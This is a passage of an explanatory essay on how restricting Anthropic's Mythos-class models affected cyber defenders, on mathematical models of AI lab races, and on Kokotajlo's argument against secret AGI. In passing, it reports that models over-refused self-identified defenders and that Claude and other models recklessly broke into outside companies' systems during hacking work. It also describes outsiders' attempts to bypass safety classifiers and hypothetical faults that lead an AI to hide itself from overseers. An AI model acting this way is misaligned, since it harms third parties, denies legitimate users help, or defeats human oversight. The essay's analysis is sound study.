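Models refused students who explained that they were authorized defenders 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for other students. Rewording the refused requests without the explanation lowered the rate, which suggests that the explanation itself contributed to the refusals. Campbell and colleagues think the models may have learned to treat such claims as a trick. Suspicion of such claims is reasonable. Soni and Singh reported for Reuters that attackers had recently fooled AI models by posing as defenders, which made companies reluctant to relax their safeguards.

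A lab can avoid this problem by checking who its users are before they ask for help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a trial of this kind, which began five months before the attack. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the program only after the attack, too late for the first days of the investigation. Such programs also give AI companies a say in which defenders get the best tools, as Axios notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

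Governments can cut off defenders as well. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Researchers quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) doubted that Chinese developers or state-backed hackers would give up similar tools.

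Commey suggests two arrangements for emergencies. A provider could offer identified investigators a mode with fewer refusals and record everything they do in it. Or organizations such as power companies could keep a vetted model with unpublished weights on their own computers. This would have saved Hugging Face from having to search for a model that would not refuse its requests. But if the model were more capable than anything publicly available, every organization with a copy would be another place someone could steal it from.

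## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

The best recent test of a head start for defenders began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The general-purpose model's programming skill also made it very good at hacking, and Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos Preview could also write exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack a system), often with no human help.

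Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting the model. It had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs, and it expected other developers to reach the same abilities soon, perhaps including some who would be less careful. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders access so they could fix as much as possible before then. The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By early June the project had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

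On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they flag. Glasswing partners got the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. The public has had most of the abilities of a Mythos-class model since June 9, apart from an interruption of under three weeks due to US export controls, but not its full hacking ability. In October, Anthropic let more security professionals apply to use that ability, with three levels of access.

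Anthropic had thus replaced withholding with filtering, so safety depended on how well the filter worked. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a single trick that would unlock everything the filter blocked. They failed, although the UK's AISI made progress toward one in a brief test. Researchers at Amazon did get Fable 5 to point out some software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, so this bypass did not expose any ability unique to Fable 5.

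### What defenders did with the time

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws in the two highest severity grades, according to Anthropic's update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

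These companies could repair their own code, but the work piled up for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, check that it is real, judge how serious it is and write a report, and then a maintainer has to design and publish a fix. Anthropic hired six security firms to help with the checking. Maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious bug, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Anthropic concluded that software security was now limited by how fast people could verify, report and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them.

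Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, quotes the May count, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

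Between these dates maintainers patched 532 flaws, but Anthropic reported another 3,491, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, to 4,458. The true number is probably smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some of the 3,225 reports sent without an independent check must be false alarms. The November figures also include flaws found by other Claude models. But a patch protects only the users who install it. The security firms had also confirmed more than 4,000 flaws that Anthropic had not passed on to maintainers, in some cases because somebody else had already reported them.

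Outsiders have found these records hard to check. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed list, while its summary page claimed 421 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which shows a drawback of delaying disclosure but also means that some flaws get fixed without Anthropic's help. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* calls the low number of patches "weird" and Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic's reason for withholding details is that attackers could use them until users have installed the fixes.

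In May, Anthropic started selling business customers a tool that scans their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Within three weeks, customers had used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The two sets of flaws may differ in severity, but the speed of repair seems to have depended more on who owned the code than on which model found the flaws.

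### How exceptional the model was

The announcement described a large improvement in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses the two skills separately and reaches a different conclusion about each.

Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen benchmarks into one index for exploits, which placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was two to three months ahead of the trend. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview could often write an exploit that let an attacker run any code on the target, which earlier models could rarely do.

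The model's improvement at finding flaws is harder to measure, because every available benchmark for this was already too easy. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 large organizations had published, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Results from curl, a heavily audited program library for transferring data, support this. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one new vulnerability, of low severity, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools.

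Others tried to repeat the finds Anthropic had showcased. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the founder of AISLE, a company with its own AI bug-hunting system, gave eight models the code in which Mythos Preview had discovered a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight detected the flaw, and some of the models AISLE tested were small and open. Their task was easier than Mythos Preview's, because AISLE had picked out the relevant snippet for them, while Mythos Preview had to find it in an entire operating system. A defender could partly make up for this by running a cheap model over every snippet, but that would probably produce a lot of false alarms, and people are already struggling to check the real ones.

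Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview did improve on older models in raising fewer false alarms and in judging which flaws were serious. Garrity's figures cast some doubt on the improvement in judging seriousness. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there.

If Epoch AI is right, Anthropic was mainly withholding the ability to write exploits. That makes sense as a way to prevent misuse, because an attacker can do little with a flaw until an exploit exists. Defenders need exploits less, though writing one is a good way to confirm that a flaw is real. But Epoch's view also implies that companies could have done a good part of Glasswing's bug-hunting with models already on the market if they had been willing to pay.

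### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI was close behind from the start. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalizing a similar model for a small set of companies. When GPT-5.5 came out later that month, some people thought it was as good as Mythos Preview. They had some reason to, because some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that performed about as well as GPT-5.5. Other comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

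AISI then tested the newer version that Glasswing partners were using. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated network, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

By the summer, four publicly released closed models had also managed the first of these feats, one of them in 7 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.) The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models, so ordinary customers would not have got the same help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also had reduced safeguards when it took part in the attack on Hugging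 Face, so customers would not have got that help either.

Open-weight models took longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June, stalled at step 11 of the 32. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July, got to step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. Given 41 known flaws in the Chrome software that runs web pages' code, it never wrote an exploit that could run arbitrary code, while the most capable models wrote one for 20 of the flaws on average.

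GLM-5.3 followed about five months after Mythos Preview, and some people think it reached the same level. The evidence is better for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on November 4. AISI compared it with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses and found the two about equal, though neither could complete AISI's hardest network. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. An open-weight model has therefore reached Mythos Preview's level at attacking networks, seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

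It is less certain that any open-weight model has caught up in writing exploits, where Mythos Preview was most exceptional. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data from the model before publishing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes this as deliberately reducing the model's ability to write working exploits. If this worked, Moonshot's choice has prolonged Mythos Preview's lead in writing exploits. Anthropic's restricted release could not have done that, and the next developer may decide differently.

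Anthropic had expected many other companies to develop models of this class within six to twelve months, according to SC Media UK. OpenAI reached that level sooner on some tests, but the estimate was about right for developers of open-weight models.

### Lambert's case for open weights

The announcement led to calls for restrictions on open-weight models from people who feared that the world's software might not be ready when an open model with the same abilities appeared. Nathan Lambert objected the same week in his Interconnects newsletter post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He pointed out that similar fears about open weights after GPT-2 and GPT-4 had passed. He argued that concerns about hacking called for measures against that particular ability, and that a country that banned open models altogether would lose its influence over them to another country. He also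 thought it untenable for the security of international infrastructure to depend on one private company, when other organizations might use a strong open model to harden their own software.

Lambert also argued that cost would stop most people who could download a model of this size from running it. He guessed that it would take around 100 top-end chips, at something like $10,000 a day. This argument has held up less well, because attackers can share hardware by paying a hosting company for each request. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its 32-step attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2. A hosting company could at least watch for abuse, but attackers can choose which company they use.

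Lambert conceded that the danger was more tangible this time, and that releasing weights might become "morally grey" above some level of hacking ability. He also called it a blessing that open models usually trail closed ones by 6 to 18 months. His argument against restricting open weights in general therefore doesn't count against Anthropic's decision, and even relies on leading labs keeping their best models closed for a while.

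By October Lambert had gone further, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights in April, with more attacks but no sudden change in the level of risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had happened. Then a wave of disclosures, known as "Black October", revealed critical flaws in widely used software, and was followed by a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but admits he is nervous about it.

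The quiet month after GLM-5.3 is weak evidence about what an accidental release in April would have done. Defenders had spent five months repairing software before GLM-5.3 came out, and they would not have had that time after an April release. Someone who thought the head start had worked would have predicted the same quiet month. October is also hard to interpret, because a surge in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding more flaws, and it is difficult to tell how many attacks involved an open-weight model.

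### Who was protected

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro two days after Anthropic's November count, which listed 4,458 reported flaws with no known patch. Attackers would still have to find these flaws, and many are probably minor. But for many open-source projects, the head start ended before the repairs were finished. It helped most where an organization had the model and controlled its own code, as Mozilla did. For the volunteers, more people to write fixes would have helped more than a longer wait, as the formula for head starts also suggests.

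Withholding Mythos Preview probably prevented some misuse in the meantime, because criminals could not download anything as good at writing exploits. Nobody can count how many attacks this prevented, but the number depends on how much worse the public models of the time were.

The restriction did not stop Anthropic from running the model. Anthropic had used it for weeks before April 7, and by late May had spent several months scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects with it. Much of this was hacking with little human steering, and other Claude models broke into real companies' systems while doing the same kind of work. The model had plenty of opportunity inside the lab to act against Anthropic's intentions, had it been inclined to.

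Choosing users carefully also doesn't make up for misjudging the model. At its release in June, Mythos 5 scored low for misaligned behavior on Anthropic's automated tests, about the same as Opus 4.8. By September, after looking more closely at the break-ins during its hacking tests, Anthropic thought the model had been reckless.

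## How openness and secrecy affect the race between labs

A lab that is well ahead of its rivals can stop to test a model or repair its safeguards and still be first. If it publishes its methods, its rivals catch up sooner, and the same delay may let them overtake it. Openness could therefore make labs more likely to race carelessly.

Bostrom thought openness mattered more for making the race between labs closer than for possibly speeding up AI as a whole. If every lab has the same algorithms, the labs differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. Suppose a lab has built an advanced AI and needs another six months to develop and test a way of controlling it. It can do this work and still be first if it has a year's lead, but with only three months it must either skip some of the work or let a possibly less careful rival overtake it. A lab in a close race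 would also struggle to accept a safety measure that made its AI much slower. Having more labs near the front also makes it more likely that at least one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. It keeps a small group from monopolizing the benefits of AI as easily, and it lets outsiders look for dangers. A lab may need that outside scrutiny because people fool themselves more easily about how safe a system is than about how capable it is. Labs that expect to share the benefits whoever wins have less reason to put speed before safety. Openness also has fewer drawbacks early on, since rivals would probably have learned the early findings anyway by the time the race is decided. A lab could start open and close later, as OpenAI did, so early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits. Bostrom tentatively believed that closer competition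 makes advanced AI harder to control.

### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already modeled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *m*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.8 scores 0.7, and if it wins, the risk of disaster is 20%.

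Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the equilibrium takes only a little algebra. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap *d* and chooses safety *s*. To win, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, so winning is worth about *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can take precautions up to the point where these are equal, which gives

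*s* = *d*/*e*

With *e* = 1 and capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If publication lets the runner-up close half the gap, the leader's safety falls to 0.15 and the risk rises to 85%. A leader ahead by 1 or more can take every precaution.

Teams behave differently when they know less. If each of *n* teams knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which is *x*/2 for two teams with full enmity. If teams don't know even their own capabilities, they all choose *m*/(*en*). In every case, safety stops at 1. The formulas give these average risks of disaster:

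| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *m* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *m* = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams, *m* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *m* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The top row shows how knowledge can raise the danger. A team with capability 1.5 that knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.75. If it learns that the rival's capability is 1.2, it cuts its safety level to 0.3. If it learns that the rival's capability is only 0.1, it raises its safety level, but only to 1, although its lead is 1.4. Part of a very large lead therefore adds no safety, so it doesn't make up for the precautions that teams drop in close races.

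Teams that don't know their own strength are even more careful. In the two-team race with *m* = 2, cutting safety by one percentage point adds half a point to a team's chance of winning. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a point of risk. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to cut safety.

Openness can be safer than secrecy in this model. In the bottom row, where enmity is milder and skimping on safety helps a team more than skill does, the risk is lower when every team knows all teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

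"Information" in the model means knowing how capable the teams are, which is roughly what outsiders learn from an announcement or a test score. Publishing methods changes the capabilities themselves. With two fully hostile teams and *m* = 2, revealing everyone's position raises the risk from 33% to 42%. If positions are already public and shared methods halve the spread of capabilities, from *m* = 4 to *m* = 2, the risk rises from 23% to 42%. If the methods also let three more teams join, it reaches 67%. These figures depend on the values chosen, but they suggest that sharing methods can be considerably more dangerous than revealing who is ahead.

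### How realistic the assumptions are

So far, the AI race has had more than one winner. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell leading models, and a lab that comes second still earns a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race of many rounds in which teams share the benefits in proportion to their speed, and teams that took the risk lose all they have gained if there is a disaster. Faster teams still gain more, but a team has less reason to risk everything to be first. Assuming a single winner would be more realistic if the first AGI could improve itself so fast that nobody caught up.

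Safety work often slows a lab down, as when OpenAI paused part of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. But some safety work also makes a product better. Business customers, for instance, don't want an agent that breaks into other companies' systems. A lab has no reason to drop a precaution whose benefits outweigh the delay, however close the race is.

The least realistic assumption may be that teams know how much risk they are taking. Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5, for example. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Even with a two-year lead, a lab that overestimates its safety could cause a disaster unless it used the time to look for faults. The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can do harm, but in 2026 AI models from four companies broke into outsiders'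 systems.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and they turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. If labs behave similarly, research that helps trailing labs catch up could make them more careful. But the players faced a private risk in a game, and a company's board may react differently to falling behind.

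### When labs can watch each other and respond

Teams in the Armstrong model choose their level of safety once, but real labs can slow down, see what their rivals do, and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can do this. Safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. Each firm can race at full speed, pause, or keep level with safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

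The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", roughly the rate at which disaster would strike if both firms raced. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

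With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research ran at 90% of the firms' top speed, the thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and firms would benefit from restraint at much lower levels of danger. This is a reason to publish safety findings even during a race.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys its model. This makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Under the values above, with a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm in the model's units. Breaking away is worth about 0.34 if the rival notices at once, but almost 0.42 if the rival takes very long to notice. The firms can therefore sustain pacing if the delay is short, but not if it is long. If the hazard is high enough, however,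 they can sustain it whatever the delay.

This is the opposite of the result in the Armstrong model, where knowing a rival's position tended to raise the danger. A team in that model can use the knowledge only to decide how many precautions to drop, while a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use it to check that rivals aren't exploiting its restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's model may even understate the problem with hidden progress, since it assumes that an AI system poses no risk until the firm deploys it. The Hugging Face attack showed that a system can pose a risk before then.

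Danger does not slow the race in every model. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players keep racing if they fear that a rival will deploy AGI first, however large the catastrophe would be. Which model fits better depends largely on whether a lab that holds back still has time to respond if its rival presses ahead. Leading labs at least say they want to hold back. In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon voiced support.

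### Why labs that are behind publish more

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats openness as a choice each team makes to win, whereas the models above all treat it as a condition of the race. A team that opens its AI model gets help from the community, such as bug fixes, ideas and recruits, but its rivals also learn from the model. Each team cares about its distance from its best rival, so it opens its model only if doing so helps it more than it helps that rival.

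Suppose three labs have progress scores of 100, 95 and 70 (the figures are invented). If the leader opens its model, it gains 4 points and the runner-up gains 8. That would cut the leader's advantage from 5 points to 1, so it keeps its model closed. If the last lab opens its model, it also gains 4 points, but the leader gains only 1. The gap between them narrows from 30 points to 27, so the last lab benefits from opening.

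*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) uses the economics of selling AI to reach a similar conclusion, that a company gains more by staying closed the further it is ahead of the open alternatives. This fits 2026 fairly well, since Moonshot and Z.AI publish weights while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed.

Mladenovic and colleagues do not include safety in their model, but their result has implications for it. The labs whose methods would make the race closest if published have the strongest commercial reasons to keep them secret. A weaker lab's release does little to reduce the leaders' technical advantage, though it may help other weak labs catch up with one another.

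Free models also affect how profitable racing is. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* assumes that customers pay a company only for what its model offers beyond the best free one. Suppose customers value a company's current model at $80, its planned successor at $100 and the free model at $60. The company can charge $20 now and $40 after the upgrade, a gain of $20. If the free model improves to $90, the current model earns nothing and the successor earns $10, so the gain from upgrading falls to $10. On this view, better open models make racing less profitable. But a company that will earn nothing without an upgrade may feel it has to race, and a government that had stopped trying to catch up might start again if a strong open model brought its researchers close to the leading labs.

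### What rivals do when they hear of progress

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that announcing milestones toward AGI would make rivals race harder. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and the Chinese government to find out about American progress anyway. If he is right, a lab gains little safety by keeping quiet about what it has built.

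*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race too, so rivals' effort is not fixed. Even labs already working at full effort can change what they work on, and news of a breakthrough may show them where to look or help them raise money.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is a well-documented example. Whether their solutions can break down was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that on September 1, 2026, OpenAI researchers heard rumors that two of these problems had been solved, and the company set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones. According to OpenAI's own account, quoted by Willison, the solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents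 produced roughly 130 billion tokens on this problem alone.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and a collaborator had been using AI to work on the same problem. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI, which apparently already had a team working on the problem, turned to a neglected part of it after learning of the pair's work. OpenAI denied the allegations about the proof's origins, according to the magazine's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI itself says that rumors and a jump in its model's performance helped prompt the effort.

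A lab can respond to a rival's progress within days, even if nobody publishes anything. But OpenAI responded by redirecting computing power to a mathematics problem, which is different from speeding up the development of AGI or dropping precautions to do so.

The announcement of Mythos Preview is a less clear case. Ding (2026) notes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI was already finalizing a similar model on the day of the announcement. It expanded its access program for defenders a week later, but the program had existed since February, and giving defenders better tools isn't the kind of haste that makes a race dangerous.

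In Ding's own model, a lab finds evidence of a dangerous ability and decides whether to warn the public. A warning helps defenders, but a rival may take it as a sign that the lab has made progress, and speed up. Advanced labs have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. In one example, they report 18% of their dangerous findings, while less advanced labs report 28%, and the rival speeds up after 61% of the warnings. When labs can also report to defenders confidentially, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and both kinds of lab report almost a third of their findings. Adding this confidential option makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

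Ding picked these values for illustration. A more general result is that a lab's warnings make accidents less likely, even though they may hurry rivals, if the lab gains nothing from them except a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a lab would stay silent if warning made accidents more likely. This no longer holds if the lab gets publicity or a large enough subsidy for speaking up. OpenAI's Altman called the presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", and if he was right, Anthropic's willingness to give the warning is weaker evidence that it made anyone safer.

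### Fear of a hidden lead

Secrecy can also make a race worse, because rivals who can't see what a lab has may assume it is more advanced than it is and prepare for that. The Soviet physicist Flerov inferred that the Americans were building a bomb from the absence of fission papers in their journals. The Manhattan Project began partly out of fear of a German bomb program, which the Americans couldn't check on and which turned out to be small.

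*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing in turn encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Officials afraid of falling behind might then accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI. Better information would calm them only if the rival was weaker than they feared, and it could alarm them just as much if the rival was ahead.

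### Howard's proposal

On June 10, 2026, the day after Anthropic released Fable 5, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a way to slow recursive self-improvement. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard reasoned that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance" and that the rule would also prevent a dangerous imbalance of power (quoted in Willison, 2026). He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for such research while restricting others. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, but he argued that a lab that does, and has the best model, should prevent its own staff from using it for frontier research.

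The rule would stop a leading lab from using its best model to extend its lead, which is one way a single company could come to dominate AI. But the frontier would still advance. If the leader is at 100 and the runner-up uses the leader's model to go from 95 to 105, the frontier advances by 5 and the runner-up becomes the leader. It then has to stop using its own best model for research, but the lab it overtook may use that model to reach 110. The rule might slow each step, since the leader has to work with weaker tools, but it also keeps the labs close together, which is the situation Bostrom worried about. A lab could also avoid the rule by not releasing its best model, because a model that nobody outside the lab has seen can't be top-ranked.

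### Which effect is larger in 2026

The argument that secrecy gives a lab more time for safety work assumes that the lab is ahead of its rivals. In late 2026, the best public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close in capability, so there was little sign that any of them had a lead. One of them may be further ahead than it appears because of an unreleased model. But secrecy has not given any of the three an obvious six-month lead in which to do the extra safety work Bostrom describes.

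Secrecy probably does more to keep other labs away from the front. Well-funded labs with much less computing power have stayed several months behind. If a leading lab published the weights of its best unreleased model, much of that delay would disappear at once. With more labs near the front, labs would probably take less care. Besides the Armstrong results, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed. The danger of tightening the race by sharing frontier methods and weights therefore seems larger than the goodwill a lab would earn.

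Announcing what a lab has already built looks less risky than hiding it. The leading rivals are already racing hard and often hear rumors, so an announcement adds little to their effort, though it may redirect it. Hidden progress makes it harder for labs to trust one another to slow down. This judgment rests mostly on theory and a few episodes, because nobody has measured whether labs with larger leads spend more on safety. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack suggests that the link between lead and safety is weaker than the Armstrong model implies, because the company held back some of its training even with rivals close behind.

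## What is lost when AI research is kept secret

Besides affecting the race between labs, secrecy limits how many people can look for faults in an AI system and how many have a say in what it does. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that these limits make secrecy dangerous in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025). He uses "AGI" to mean an AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task.

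### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Kokotajlo guessed that labs typically had a new capability for three to nine months before they announced it. He expected them to wait longer as they approached AGI, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, competition and being shut down. Secrecy would also be easier once AI did much of the research and fewer people needed to know.

A few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the AI could be trusted. An equally small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their worries to act on. They might have to decide, for example, whether to retrain the system at great cost so that people could monitor its thinking, or whose orders it should follow if the company and the government disagreed. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely end up with a superhuman system that they wrongly believed was aligned.

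His reason is that some faults make a system try to stop people from noticing and fixing them. A hurried project will probably produce a few such faults among many harmless ones, and even one could be catastrophic if the system has enough access and responsibility.

More reviewers would improve the odds of catching such a fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 30 insiders has a 2% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one does is about 45%. If 10,000 outsiders also look, and each has only a 0.02% chance because they know the system less well, the chance that someone notices it rises to about 93%. This assumes that reviewers miss the fault independently. But if the system can fool a test that everyone relies on, 10,000 reviewers may do no better than 30.

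Even if the AI were aligned, secrecy would leave the few people who controlled it with unprecedented power. They could use it to take over the government or, less drastically, to avoid a trial for earlier reckless decisions. Kokotajlo expects them to tell the White House but doubts this would restrain them much. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

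Kokotajlo compares a secret AGI project to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding. They failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, so Stalin knew more about the bomb than Congress did. Before the first test, some of the project's physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued about the risk and concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to face equally serious questions with fewer calculations and more guesswork, because nobody has laws of cognition that predict what goals a neural network will learn.

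The comparison supports his claim that secrecy can keep information from a country's own legislature more effectively than from a determined foreign rival. Secrecy probably still delayed the Soviet bomb.

Kokotajlo doesn't want labs to publish model weights, which terrorists could use. He proposes that once AI passes some agreed level, labs should

- publish the best scores their internal models achieve;
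- let at least 10,000 outside researchers use every model the lab uses internally, under heavy monitoring;
- publish a "safety case", a document that explains why the lab thinks it isn't endangering the public, and keep it up to date;
- let employees criticize the safety case in public without asking permission.

Events since then have only partly fit his prediction. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview while withholding the model, and released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an unreleased model helped find. The public therefore knows that such models exist and roughly how capable they are, but knows much less about how they behave.

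### Objections from readers

Some commenters on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* thought its proposals would help competitors too much. One pointed out that American companies don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Internal test scores and employees' remarks would show rivals which research to pursue and help them raise money, and access to the models would let rivals distill them. Another commenter replied that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it.

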